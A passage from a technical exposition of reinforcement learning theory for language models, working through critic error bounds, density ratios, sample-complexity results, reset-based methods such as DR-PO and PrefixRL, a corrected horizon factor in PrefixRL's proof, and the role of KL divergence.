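Averaged over z, this excess is (f − Q)². The factor f + Q − 2z lies between −2 and 2, so the variance of the excess is at most four times its mean. A candidate closer to the truth has a smaller mean excess, which makes it harder to distinguish from the truth, but the comparison is also less noisy. The probability that f fits N examples as well as the truth falls exponentially with N times the mean squared error of f. Summing this probability over all candidates puts log|F| into the bound.

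The constant of 256 is larger than necessary. For independent examples, the same argument with Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random variables with small variance, gives a constant below 10. With a million candidate functions and δ = 0.01, reducing the mean squared error to 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1) takes about 490,000 examples with the larger constant and 17,000 with the smaller one.

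Neither constant makes the bound useful for a large neural network. A critic with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, so log|F| is about 9 × 10¹⁰. With the constant 256, the bound then requires about 2 × 10¹⁵ examples. Networks generalise from far fewer, so log|F| is best read as a placeholder for some measure of effective complexity. Chang and colleagues note that covering numbers, which count functions only up to a chosen precision, can replace |F| when the class is infinite.

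The requirement that F contain the true Q-function is also a strong one, because each update changes the policy and therefore its Q-function. Setlur and colleagues assume that F contains the Q-function of every policy in the model's class, while Chang and colleagues assume this only for the policies that training produces. If the best function in F has a mean squared error of m, the lemma in *Hybrid RL* adds 3m to the bound, and more data does not reduce that term.

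### A critic that is accurate in the wrong states

The guarantee concerns an average over ν, the distribution that supplied the examples. The update needs accuracy somewhere else. Take the performance difference lemma for a good policy μ and the current policy πₜ, and write each true Q-value as the critic's estimate plus an error. The one-step inequality takes care of the estimates. What remains, at each position in the response, is

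average over the states that μ visits of Σₐ (Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)) (μ(a | s) − πₜ(a | s))

So the critic must be accurate in the states that the good policy μ visits, both for the actions μ takes there and for those πₜ takes. Errors in states μ never reaches do not enter this expression. An error that is the same for every action in a state cancels, because each policy's action probabilities add up to one.

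The hidden-string problem shows how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. Let the string have ten binary symbols, let πₜ be uniform, and let the critic always output 0. If the examples come from random positions in the uniform policy's responses, most have a true Q-value of 0, and the critic's mean squared error is about 0.0002. The error rises to 0.13, about 680 times larger, if the examples come from random positions in the correct string. At the last symbol of that string, the critic's error is 1, the largest possible, because choosing the correct symbol there guarantees success.

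Training on the uniform policy's own responses would probably produce this critic. As in the 1-in-1,000 problem, a batch of 64 completions usually contains no success, so a critic that is 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly. The update then multiplies every probability by exp(0) = 1, which leaves the policy unchanged.

Moving from one distribution to another can multiply a mean squared error by at most the largest density ratio between them. Here that ratio is 1,024, because the uniform policy produces the complete correct string with probability 1/1,024.

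### Density ratios and the relative condition number

Early guarantees for approximate dynamic programming, a family of methods that improve a policy using estimated values, depended on the critic's largest error in any state, which supervised learning does not control. Later guarantees used an average error multiplied by a density ratio, C∞, which compares the training data with the states that any possible policy might visit. Agarwal and colleagues instead use D∞, the ratio from their bounds for the plain gradient, which compares the data only with the states that a good policy visits. D∞ is never larger than C∞, but in a problem such as the hidden string it still grows exponentially with the string's length.

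For linear critics, part of the error grows by a much smaller factor. Suppose the critic is w · φ(s, a), where φ lists d features of the state and action. If the fitted weights differ from the best weights by a vector u, the resulting mean squared difference under a distribution v is uᵀΣᵥu, where Σᵥ is the average of φφᵀ under v. The *relative condition number* is

κ = maximum over u of (uᵀ Σ_d* u) / (uᵀ Σ_ν u)

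where d* is a distribution over the states that the good policy visits and ν is the distribution from which training starts its rollouts. It is the largest factor by which an error in the weights can grow between ν and d*.

κ can be much smaller than D∞. In a simple example without actions, 1,000 states are evenly spaced from x = 0 to x = 1. The training data cover them uniformly, while a good policy spends all its time at x = 1. D∞ is then 1,000. But if the critic is a straight line a + bx, κ is only about 4, because samples from the other states also help determine the line's height at x = 1.

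Now suppose that the true value is 1 at x = 1 and 0 everywhere else. The best straight line is almost flat. Its mean squared error is 0.001 over all the states, but its squared error at x = 1 is nearly 1, almost 1,000 times larger. More data would not help, because no straight line fits these values.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat the two sources of error separately. The *statistical error*, ε_stat, is the additional mean squared error from fitting to a finite sample, and κ multiplies it. The *approximation error*, ε_approx, is the mean squared error of the best function in the class, and D∞ multiplies it. Up to constants, and with two actions per state, the suboptimality gap of the best policy in T iterations is at most

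√((κ ε_stat + D∞ ε_approx)/(1 − γ)³) + 1/((1 − γ)√T)

More samples reduce ε_stat and more iterations reduce the last term, but neither affects the approximation error, so the bound cannot fall below √(D∞ ε_approx/(1 − γ)³). This floor can be high. With γ = 0.99, values in this setting can reach 100, and even with D∞ = 1, the critic's typical approximation error would have to be about 0.01 to bring the floor down to 10.

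The term with D∞ can also be far too pessimistic. The theorem behind the bound uses the *transfer error*, the error of the best fit measured directly on the good policy's states, and D∞ only gives an upper limit on it. If the true values in the straight-line example were close to linear, the transfer error would be small even though D∞ is 1,000. Whether this helps a language model depends on the shape of its Q-function. Setlur and colleagues measured how often a model solved a problem when it continued from longer and longer parts of a correct solution. The success rate stayed near zero until the text included a key step, then jumped. A critic that changes only gradually along a solution would be wrong near such a jump, much like the straight line.

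κ is also easier to keep small than D∞. For any closed and bounded set of d-dimensional feature vectors, there is a starting distribution on at most d² state–action pairs for which κ is at most d, and Agarwal and colleagues show how to construct it from the features alone. Choosing a starting distribution with a small D∞ requires knowing which states a good policy visits, information that training is meant to provide.

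When the critic estimates Q-values, both error terms in the bound also grow with the square root of the number of actions, so they are about 220 times larger with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens than with two actions. Fitting advantages instead avoids this factor, but κ then depends on the policies produced during training, so nobody can bound it in advance from the features.

### From ε⁻⁶ to ε⁻²

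Agarwal and colleagues fit the critic with N steps of stochastic gradient descent, which leaves a statistical error of order 1/√N. The square root of this error appears in the bound, so the critic contributes N^(−1/4) to the gap. The bound guarantees a gap of ε when N is of order ε⁻⁴ and the number of iterations T is of order ε⁻². The total number of samples is the product NT, which is of order ε⁻⁶, so halving the gap takes 64 times as many samples.

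Much of this sample requirement comes from the method of analysis. Agarwal and colleagues remark that an exact least-squares fit, under further conditions on the features, has a statistical error of order d/N, which reduces N to order ε⁻² and the total to ε⁻⁴. Yuan and colleagues reduced the total to order ε⁻², apart from logarithms, by increasing the step size geometrically, so that the number of iterations grows only with log(1/ε). But their result requires bounded features, a non-singular feature covariance matrix and finite density ratios, and its error floor is higher.

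Barua and Khodadadian, in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, study the tabular setting with S states, A actions and a horizon of H. They prove that on the order of SAH⁴/ε² samples are enough for the natural policy gradient, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers.

These results differ in how the algorithm may collect data. The strongest common assumption is *generative access*, which lets the algorithm query any state and action and observe a random next state. (The literature calls such a simulator a generative model, but the term does not refer to language models here.) A weaker assumption allows only rollouts from a fixed starting distribution. The weakest allows only a single continuous run, so the algorithm must learn from the states it happens to visit.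 Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* that order ε⁻² samples are enough even under this weakest assumption, when the values are stored in a table.

| Result | Critic and policy | Access | Samples for a gap of ε | Which policy the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | linear features | rollouts from a fixed starting distribution | 1/((1 − γ)¹¹ε⁶) | best of the run |
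| Yuan and colleagues, advantages | linear features | rollouts from a fixed starting distribution | 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | last |
| Yuan and colleagues, Q-values | linear features | rollouts from a fixed starting distribution | 1/((1 − γ)⁷ε²) | last |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | table | one continuous run | 1/ε² (other factors omitted) | average or last, depending on the step size |
| Barua and Khodadadian | table | generative | SAH⁴/ε² | last |

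The table omits constants and logarithms. The powers of 1 − γ for the linear critics come from Barua and Khodadadian's own comparison. A sample here is a single step, so for a language model it would be one token, not one response. Rewards can reach 1 at every step in all of these settings, which makes the dependence on H and 1 − γ worse than it would be with a single final reward. For the linear critics, ε is the error beyond the minimum set by the approximation error.

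### Why counts of states say little about text

Generative access is easy to get for text, because a model can continue from any partial response. It is a strong assumption for a robot, which cannot return to an arbitrary position in the middle of a task.

Even with this access, the sample counts for tabular methods are too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and a bound proportional to the number of states requires more samples than that. In a table, a sample from one state provides no information about any other. The lower bound therefore reflects how many samples it takes to learn about states one by one when they have nothing in common, whereas a language model can apply what it learns on one algebra problem to the next.

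Barua and Khodadadian's setting also differs from text generation because it assumes known rewards and unknown transition probabilities. Their lower bound comes from the difficulty of estimating those probabilities. In text generation, the transitions are known and the learner has to find out which responses earn a reward, so neither their upper bound nor their lower bound applies directly.

Shorter rollouts are another way to save samples. Liu, Li and Wei (2025), in *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation*, replace complete rollouts with temporal-difference evaluation, which updates the value of a state from the next reward and the current estimate for the next state. In the tabular setting with generative access, this needs order SA/((1 − γ)⁷ε²) samples, fewer by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) than earlier results for mirror descent. The method looks less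 attractive when the only reward comes at the end. If all estimates start at zero, each round of one-step evaluation moves information about the final reward back one token, so the estimate for the start of a 1,000-token response would stay at zero for almost 1,000 rounds.

### Resetting to stored responses

An algorithm with generative access can choose the states where it collects data for the critic. Stored responses are one source of promising states.

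*Hybrid RL* tests the idea with a value-based method that fits its critic to a mixture of stored and new data. The problem was a combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions at each step. One wrong action ruled out the highest reward, so random choices would succeed with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. One stored data set had states from an optimal policy but random actions, and imitating those actions failed completely. Song and colleagues' method solved the problem with 500,000 stored samples and at most 25 million new ones, about five to ten times fewer in total than the best earlier method without stored data. Stored data can thus help a critic if it contains the right states, even if its actions are random.

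Dataset Reset Policy Optimization (DR-PO), which Chang and colleagues proposed for training on human preferences, applies this to text. It starts from a supervised fine-tuned model π_SFT, a set of responses from that model, and a smaller set of response pairs in which people marked the better one. From the pairs, it fits a reward model. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Pick a stored response at random and cut it off at a random point.
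2. Let the current policy continue from there, and score the result with the reward model. Repeat the first two steps N times.
3. Fit a critic by least squares, using the state at each cut, the first new token and the total reward that followed.
4. Update the policy in every state.

The update has a second KL penalty, of strength λ, that ties the policy to the supervised model. Its solution is

πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ π_SFT(a | s)^(ηλ/(1+ηλ)) · πₜ(a | s)^(1/(1+ηλ)) · exp(ηQ̂(s, a)/(1+ηλ))

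With λ = 0, this is the ordinary natural policy gradient step. A positive λ also pulls the policy back towards π_SFT at every update, because the reward model is only reliable for responses similar to its training data.

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π* that the stored data cover. Let C_ST be the largest density ratio between π* and π_SFT for any state and action at the same position in the response. Chang and colleagues assume that C_ST is finite, that the same ratio for whole responses is finite, and that the true reward function and all the necessary Q-functions belong to the classes in use. If the total reward is at most 1, the gap between π* and the trained policy is, with high probability, at most the sum of

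- an error from the reward model, which shrinks with the number of labelled pairs,
- 2H √C_ST times the critic's error, which is of order √(log(T|F|/δ)/N),
- 2H^(3/2) log C_ST / √T, from the limited number of iterations,
- λH log C_ST, from the second penalty.

The whole-response ratio comes from the reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of complete responses. A smaller λ reduces the last term but increases the first, because it lets the policy move further from the responses the reward model was trained on. If a program checks the answers instead, there is no reward model, so the first term disappears and λ can be zero.

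In ordinary on-policy training, the relevant density ratio for the critic is between π* and the current policy. This ratio changes at every update and becomes very large if the current policy almost stops using a token that π* uses. Resets keep the distribution of starting states fixed, so the guarantee requires coverage only from the stored responses, not from the current policy.

But resets help only if the stored responses contain good states. In the ten-symbol hidden string problem, if the supervised model is uniform and the stored responses are ordinary samples from it, C_ST is 1,024 and resets find the correct string no more often than starting from scratch. If the stored response is the correct string, a uniform policy that continues from a random point in it succeeds about one time in ten. Setlur and colleagues' method, PrefixRL, resets to points in correct responses.

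The number of iterations in the guarantee is far from practical. For rewards of at most 1, Chang and colleagues set T to 36H³ log²C_ST/ε², which is nearly three billion when H = 53, C_ST = 10 and ε = 0.1. The batch size N is also of order 1/ε², so the total number of rollouts grows like 1/ε⁴.

The experiments used PPO instead of the natural policy gradient and reset to human-written summaries instead of samples from the supervised model. The main task was to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for PPO without resets and 31.6% for the supervised model. The two reinforcement learning methods had moved about equally far from the supervised model, with KL divergences of 16.8 and 16.3. They also had nearly identical scores on Rouge, which measures word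 overlap with the human summaries, so the evidence for an improvement comes from the reward model and GPT-4's judgements.

Chang and colleagues also varied the share of rollouts that began from a stored summary:

| Share of rollouts with a reset | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| 0% (PPO) | 60.7% |
| 25% | 61.7% |
| 50% | 66.5% |
| 75% | 64.3% |
| 100% | 68.5% |

These figures come from one training run per setting. Each win rate is measured on 600 test summaries, which gives it a standard error of about two percentage points before counting variation between training runs. The overall trend supports resets, but the differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. The summaries are also short, and the reward model scores every one. On a hard mathematics problem with a reward of 1 or 0, a policy without resets may receive no reward.

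## A bound in iterations and on-policy samples

Setlur and colleagues propose PrefixRL for problems a model almost never solves. It appends the opening part of a stored correct solution to the problem and lets the current policy write the rest. Training on these *prefixed problems* is ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning, and the model never has to imitate the stored text.

For a version of PrefixRL that uses the natural policy gradient, Setlur and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

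√(KL(μ‖π₀)/T) + √(log(T|F|/δ)/N)

T is the number of iterations, N is the number of on-policy samples per iteration, |F| is the number of candidate functions for the critic, and μ is the policy that reproduces the stored solutions. The first term is the *optimisation error*, which remains because training stops after T mirror-descent steps. The second term comes from fitting the critic to only N samples.

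The total number of samples is TN. Halving both terms takes four times as many iterations and four times as many samples per iteration, or sixteen times as many in total. Papers use N in two senses. Chang and colleagues draw N samples per iteration in their main algorithm, but in their appendix they divide N stored responses among the T iterations, which puts an extra factor of T under the square root.

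### Why prefixed problems do not change the goal

PrefixRL maximises the sum of the success rates on the original problems and on their prefixed versions. Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this sum also maximises the success rate on the original problems, so a policy cannot reach the maximum by finishing half-written solutions and neglecting the originals.

No success rate exceeds 1, and μ reaches 1 on every problem by continuing the stored solution from where the prefix ends. The maximum of the sum is therefore the number of problems, and a policy attains it only if it always succeeds on every problem, including the originals.

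The argument also covers policies that solve nearly all the problems. Suppose a quarter of the problems are originals and a policy solves 99% of the whole set on average. Even if all the failures are on originals, it solves 96% of those.

The policy class must contain μ or an equally good policy. If it contained only two policies, one that solves three prefixed versions of a problem but not the original and one that solves the original but only one prefixed version, the combined objective would wrongly choose the first. The original problems must also stay in the training set, because otherwise a policy could complete every prefix perfectly but never write such a prefix itself.

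### The algorithm

Training starts from π₁ = π₀. Each iteration t has five steps:

1. Pick a random position in the stored solutions. This gives a state s (the problem plus the solution up to that point) and the token that comes next in the stored solution.
2. Toss a fair coin. On heads, take the stored token as the action a. On tails, let the current policy πₜ choose the token.
3. Let πₜ write everything after that token, check the final answer, and record s, a and the reward z, which is 1 or 0. Repeat the first three steps N times.
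4. Fit the critic Q̂ₜ to the N examples by least squares.
5. Take the mirror-descent step, πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s) exp(ηQ̂ₜ(s, a)), in every state.

After T iterations, the algorithm returns the average of π₁, …, π_T.

A stored token's label depends on whether the current policy πₜ can finish the solution from there, not on whether the token came from a correct solution. A token that begins a good argument therefore gets a low value if πₜ cannot complete the argument.

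When the hidden string has 30 binary symbols and the starting policy is uniform, about one example in 20 earns a reward in the first iteration. Nearly all of these examples come from positions close to the end of the string. Once the policy has learned the last few symbols, examples from positions further from the end start to earn rewards too.

The "average" of the T policies means picking one at random for each response and using it throughout, which differs from averaging their next-token probabilities. If one policy always writes 00, another always writes 11, and the hidden string is 00, a random choice between them succeeds half the time, while a policy with averaged token probabilities succeeds a quarter of the time. Chang and colleagues' algorithm also returns one of its policies at random. Laboratories normally keep the last policy of a run, which the theorem does not cover, or the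 best on some test. Drawing t at random before training and stopping at the t-th policy gives the same expected success rate as the average, without storing T copies of the model.

Setlur and colleagues used a simpler update without a critic in their experiments, and they kept the same three prefixes for each problem instead of drawing a new position each time.

### What the theorem assumes

- There is one correct stored solution for every training problem.
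- The policy class contains a policy μ that reproduces each stored solution with probability 1.
- The critic class F is finite, its functions take values between 0 and 1, and it contains the Q-function of every policy in the policy class.
- KL(μ‖π₀) is finite, so the base policy gives every stored solution a positive probability.

The last condition always holds for a language model that samples from a softmax over its whole vocabulary, but the size of the divergence matters. Because μ always gives the stored solution, KL(μ‖π₀) is the average of −log π₀(y | x) over the stored solutions. Anyone who has these solutions can compute it before training with one pass of the base model over them.

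These assumptions are weaker than those of Dataset Reset Policy Optimization, because the stored states are exactly those that μ visits and there is no reward model to learn.

The assumption about the critic is the hardest to satisfy. The algorithm must also perform the update exactly in each state along the stored solutions, which a network with shared parameters can only approximate. J is the success rate on the training problems, so the theorem gives no guarantee for new ones.

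### The proof

The policy μ solves every training problem, so the gap equals J(μ) minus the average of J(πₜ) over the T iterations. The proof bounds J(μ) − J(πₜ) with the performance difference lemma, which Setlur and colleagues write as

J(μ) − J(πₜ) = average over μ's states of ⟨Qₜ, μ − πₜ⟩

where Qₜ is the true Q-function of πₜ. The right side should be a sum over the steps of a response. It is easier to follow the printed argument first and restore the missing factor afterwards.

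Writing Qₜ as Q̂ₜ + (Qₜ − Q̂ₜ) splits the right side into a part that the mirror descent analysis bounds and a part that depends on the critic's error.

**The critic's error.** The tokens in the training examples come from the mixture ρₜ = ½μ + ½πₜ. The regression guarantee, applied with failure probability δ/(2T) so that it holds in all T iterations at once, gives

average of (Q̂ₜ − Qₜ)² over μ's states and tokens from ρₜ ≤ 256 log(4T|F|/δ)/N

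The proof needs the critic's average error under μ's tokens and under πₜ's tokens. Neither policy gives any token more than twice the probability that ρₜ gives it, so the mean squared error under either policy is at most twice this bound. An average error is never larger than the root of the mean squared error, so each of the two is at most

ε_crt = 16√2 × √(log(4T|F|/δ)/N)

and together they contribute at most 2ε_crt.

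The mixture needs both πₜ's own tokens and stored tokens. If the examples contained only πₜ's own tokens, and πₜ gave the stored token a probability of one in a million, the data would almost never include a continuation from that token, and nothing would limit the critic's error there. With only stored tokens, a critic for the hidden string could fit the data perfectly by giving both symbols at each position the value of the correct one. The update would then multiply both probabilities by the same number and leave the policy unchanged.

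The printed constant is slightly larger than necessary. The expression to bound is at most the average of |Q̂ₜ − Qₜ| weighted by μ + πₜ, which equals 2ρₜ. Applying the regression guarantee directly to ρₜ removes the √2 and halves the required number of samples.

**The mirror-descent steps.** The one-step inequality, averaged over μ's states, bounds the other part of the split in each iteration. Adding up T iterations cancels the intermediate divergences, and dividing by ηT leaves

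average over t of ⟨Q̂ₜ, μ − πₜ⟩ ≤ KL(μ‖π₀)/(ηT) + η/2

The right side is smallest at η = √(2 KL(μ‖π₀)/T), where it equals √(2 KL(μ‖π₀)/T). With the critic's error, this gives

J(μ) − J(average policy) ≤ √(2 KL(μ‖π₀)/T) + 2ε_crt

which is the theorem with its constants.

The proof applies the mirror-descent inequality only in states along the stored solutions. If the update damages the policy in a state it reaches after leaving the stored path, completions through that state fail more often. This lowers the Q-values on the path, and the next critic's training examples reflect the change.

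### The horizon factor

Algorithm 1 draws its critic examples from a random step of a solution, so the proof works with averages over steps. In that form, the performance difference lemma needs a factor of H:

J(μ) − J(πₜ) = H × (average over μ's states of ⟨Qₜ, μ − πₜ⟩)

if all solutions have length H. The following calculation carries this factor through the proof. Setlur and colleagues do not print the result, although they mention both ways of counting the KL divergence.

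The critic's contribution becomes 2Hε_crt. The mirror-descent part becomes √(2H · KL(μ‖π₀)/T), the same as in the earlier guarantee for an exact critic. The result is

J(μ) − J(average policy) ≤ √(2H · KL(μ‖π₀)/T) + 2H · ε_crt

where KL(μ‖π₀) is the divergence of whole responses.

Other work confirms this form. Removing the second KL penalty and limiting the total reward to 1 reduces the bound in Chang and colleagues' proof to KL/(ηT) + Hη/2 + 2Hε, where ε is the critic's error averaged over steps. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) analyses conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share α of an improved policy into the current one. The paper also averages over time steps, and the first term of its bound on the gain is α × H × the average advantage.

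The hidden-string example shows that the lemma needs the factor of H. With H = 1,000 and a uniform policy, the advantages along the correct string sum to almost exactly 1, which is the true gap. Their average is 0.001, so the lemma as printed would imply that a policy that almost always fails is within 0.1 percentage points of optimal.

The critic term has the same problem. A critic that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.001 on examples from Algorithm 1, because only the last few positions have Q-values noticeably above zero. By the printed argument, an error of this size adds at most 0.09 to the gap. But this critic never changes the policy, so the gap stays at 1 however many iterations the algorithm runs.

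For the optimisation error, suppose the critic is exact. The table gives three readings of the same term on this string.

| Reading | Value at T = 100 | Iterations for a value of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed formula, KL averaged over states (0.69) | 0.12 | 139 |
| Printed formula, KL of the whole response (693) | 3.7 | 139,000 |
| Formula with the factor of H, KL of the whole response (693) | 118 | 139 million |

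The first reading is false. With T = 100, its step size is 0.118, and no update can raise the log-odds of a correct symbol by more than the step size. The 50th policy therefore gives each correct symbol a probability of at most 0.997, and 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. Since none of the first 50 policies succeeds more than 5% of the time, the average gap is above 0.47, whereas the first reading requires it to be below 0.12.

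The example does not refute the second reading, because a gap can never exceed 1. But the printed proof establishes that reading only when H = 1, where a whole response counts as one action and there are no partial solutions to start from.

Setlur and colleagues describe their upper bound for the hidden string as independent of the horizon. With the missing factor restored, the bound grows polynomially with the horizon, so their contrast with exponential growth still holds.

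The average length of the stored solutions can replace H in the factor, because Algorithm 1 picks uniformly among all positions in those solutions. Longer solutions therefore supply more examples. If the model may write up to 16,000 tokens but the stored solutions average 4,000, the factor is 4,000.

The factor also depends on what counts as a decision. Samanta and colleagues treat each reasoning step, rather than each token, as one action. If a response of 10,000 tokens consists of 20 such steps, H falls from 10,000 to 20 while the divergence of the whole response stays the same. The bound on the number of iterations then falls by a factor of 500 and the bound on samples per iteration by a factor of 250,000, if the critic class is no larger. However, the exact update becomes harder to compute, because it needs a normalised probability for every possible reasoning step, and these cannot all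 be listed.

### What the constants can tell a practitioner

In the printed form, with KL(μ‖π₀) = 6.9, as in the problem that the base policy solves once in 1,000 attempts, an optimisation error of 0.1 again requires 1,380 iterations. For the critic, if log|F| = 50 (about 5 × 10²¹ candidate functions), T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the bound is about 61, and reducing 2ε_crt to 0.1 requires about 12.5 million samples per iteration. This number grows only logarithmically with T, so 1,380 iterations raise it to just 12.6 million.

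Guaranteeing a gap of 0.2 would therefore take about 17 billion responses. Setlur and colleagues' main training runs had 400 iterations of 1,024 responses, or about 410,000 in total. With the factor of H restored and solutions of 1,000 tokens, the bound requires 1.4 million iterations, each with more than ten trillion samples.

Much of the size of these numbers comes from the proof, so they are not recommendations for a batch size. The sharper regression constant of 10 and the more direct treatment of the mixture reduce 12.5 million to about 245,000 without any change to the algorithm. The value of 50 for log|F| is also invented, because nobody knows what number would describe a large network's effective complexity.

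The bound shows which quantities matter and roughly how they trade off. Doubling the divergence doubles the number of iterations. Larger batches reduce the critic's error but not the optimisation error, so they stop helping once the number of steps is the limit. The bound requires one stored solution per problem but does not otherwise depend on the number of stored solutions, because training can reuse them in every iteration. It depends on the size of the vocabulary only through F.

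These proportions are accurate only to the extent that the true number of steps scales the way the bound does. In the 1-in-1,000 problem with exact steps, that number grows with the divergence, as in the bound, but depends far less on the target accuracy than it does in the bound.

### What happens without stored solutions

Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Without stored solutions, any method that learns only from the rewards of its own attempts needs about 2^H attempts on the hidden string in the worst case.

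Suppose the string is random, with all 2^H possibilities equally likely, and the learner makes M = TN attempts. Fix the learner's random choices in advance, and consider what it does as long as every attempt fails. It has no feedback to react to except "wrong", so it works through a fixed list of at most M guesses. The chance that the hidden string is on the list is at most M/2^H. If it isn't, the learner's final policy is one more guess, which adds at most 1/2^H. The expected success rate is therefore at most

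(M + 1)/2^H

and the expected gap is at least 1 minus this. Some particular string must be at least as bad as the average, so the bound also holds for a fixed string in the worst case. (The constants that Setlur and colleagues print are slightly weaker.) At H = 30, a million attempts give an expected success rate below 0.1%, and a success rate of one half takes at least 537 million attempts.

The argument does not depend on how the learner updates its policy, so it applies to the natural policy gradient, the plain gradient and random search. Letting the learner start from partial strings it chooses doesn't help, because a chosen opening and its completion still make only one guess at the whole string.

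When the correct string is already stored, the explicit upper bound requires T and N each to be of order H²/ε², so the total number of samples grows like H⁴ instead of 2^H, apart from the logarithmic factor that contains |F|. With log|F| still at 50 and a target gap of 0.2, the guaranteed total for PrefixRL falls below 2^H only when the string has about 54 symbols or more. The threshold is this high because the constants in the bound are loose, and the algorithm itself would surely need far fewer samples on a short string.

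A more basic objection is that the stored solution in this problem is the answer, so a learner that copied it would need no attempts. The result shows how valuable a correct solution is, but not that PrefixRL uses one better than imitation does.

The proof takes the stored string from an optimal policy and doesn't count the work of finding it. Finding it by sampling the uniform base policy until an attempt succeeded would take 2^H attempts on average, so the method would again need exponentially many samples, this time before training began. The separation therefore describes cases where the solution comes from a stronger model, a person or an earlier run whose computation is already done. Setlur and colleagues do count the initial sampling in their main experiments.

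Other kinds of information can also remove the exponential factor. *h1* (2025) studies a simplified model in which a problem has H steps and a response earns a reward only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, a 100-step response succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Training directly on the longest problems requires batch sizes that grow exponentially with H, while a curriculum that starts with short problems and lengthens them needs only polynomially many samples, under a mild condition on the gradients. In the same analysis, the curriculum is equivalent to giving a reward after each step. In the hidden-string example, a reward for each correct prefix would reveal the first wrong symbol in every failed attempt, so at most H failures would be enough to learn the whole string.

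Another option is to start from the model's own failed attempts. Samanta and colleagues call a state improvable if some action there has an advantage of at least a threshold τ, and write p for the share of the current policy's states that are improvable. They prove that an oracle that identifies these states reduces the samples needed per iteration by a factor of 1/p² and increases the guaranteed gain per iteration by a factor of about 1/p. But the oracle can only choose among states that the policy reaches. In practice, they replace the oracle by asking the model to find its own first mistake.

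For a hidden string of 30 symbols with τ = 0.1, the improvable states for a uniform policy are the last three positions of the correct string. They make up about one in 2.3 billion of the states the policy visits, but three in 30 of the states in the stored solution.

### Why starting in good states is not enough

Recent lower bounds for reinforcement learning with resets suggest that PrefixRL's guarantee depends as much on its assumption about the critic as on its starting points.

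In this line of work, the learner chooses from a given class of policies and can start attempts from a distribution of useful states, but it isn't given a correct next action for each state. Classical algorithms need polynomially many attempts if the class is *policy complete*, which roughly means that improving any policy in the class gives another policy in the class. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that efficient learning is impossible in general without any such assumption, but left open the case where the class contains an optimal policy.

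*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026), where μ is the distribution of starting states, settles that case. It shows that on some problems with two actions per step, a learner needs a number of attempts exponential in H to get within 1/8 of the optimum, even though the class contains an optimal policy and no policy visits any state more than four times as often as the starting distribution does.

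Li's problems contain a lock like the hidden string, but the learner's observations almost never repeat, so it cannot tell whether it started in a promising state or a hopeless one. The rewards also prevent it from learning about the lock by starting partway through. If it starts in the second half, it gets ½ or 0 with equal probability whatever it does. The same is true if it starts in the first half, unless it gets every remaining action that matters right.

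This does not contradict the bound for PrefixRL. A stored solution supplies the correct actions as well as the states, and in Li's problems those actions alone would open the lock. The PrefixRL theorem also assumes a critic class that contains every relevant Q-function. For Li's problems, such a class would have to cover every possible way of decoding the observations, so log|F| would be exponential in H. The bound would still hold, but N would be exponential too.

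Li also proves that a stronger condition on the starting distribution reduces the exponent from order H to order √H, and that no algorithm can do better under that condition. Neither condition is realistic for text. For any given text, some policy writes it with probability 1, so the starting distribution would have to give every possible text of each length a reasonable probability. The density ratio would therefore be at least the number of possible texts of that length. PrefixRL has a much weaker requirement, since it needs to cover only the states on its stored solutions, but it relies on the critic to compensate for the weaker coverage.

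## What the KL divergence between base and behaviour policy measures

KL(μ‖π₀), the divergence between the behaviour policy μ and the base policy π₀, is the only quantity in the PrefixRL bound that depends on the base policy, and the guaranteed number of iterations is proportional to it. For the same model and problem, it can be 7 or 1,000 depending on the choice of μ. Neither number measures the compute needed to find a correct solution.

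### Why μ comes first

The divergence is the average of log(μ/π₀) over responses sampled from the behaviour policy μ, so it is large when the base policy π₀ gives those responses much lower probability than μ does. If π₀ gives a stored solution probability zero, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The update could not learn that solution anyway, because it cannot raise a probability from zero. A softmax over the whole vocabulary avoids this by giving every token a positive probability, but many samplers keep only the most likely tokens at each step and so can never produce a stored solution that contains a discarded token.

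The order of the arguments comes from the one-step inequality, which relates the gap at each step to the fall in KL(μ‖πₜ). Over any number of steps, this divergence can't fall by more than its starting value, KL(μ‖π₀). On the problem that the base policy solves once in 1,000 attempts, with exact steps and η = 1, the divergence falls from 6.9 to 2.0 after five steps and 0.04 after ten. Setlur and colleagues point out that the KL(μ‖π₀) term therefore does not accumulate over iterations. The inequality's η²/2 allowance and the critic's error recur at every step, but the bound averages them over the run.

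Huang and colleagues write the KL penalty used in training as KL(π‖π₀), which puts the policy being trained first, whereas KL(μ‖πₜ) puts it second. The penalty averages over the trained policy's own responses, so estimating it doesn't require knowing a correct solution. It also barely changes when rare correct responses disappear. Suppose training reduces the success rate on the 1-in-1,000 problem to one in a billion and leaves the relative probabilities of the incorrect responses unchanged. KL(π‖π₀) is then only 0.001, although KL(μ‖π) has risen from 6.9 to 20.7.

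### Seven nats or a thousand

Suppose the base policy solves a problem with probability p. Its *conditioned policy* is what remains after discarding every incorrect response and rescaling the rest, so that π₀(y) = p × conditioned(y) for every correct y. For any μ that always answers correctly, the logarithm splits into two parts:

KL(μ‖π₀) = log(1/p) + KL(μ‖conditioned policy)

The first part depends only on how often the base policy succeeds. The second measures how much μ's solutions differ from the correct solutions the base policy would generate.

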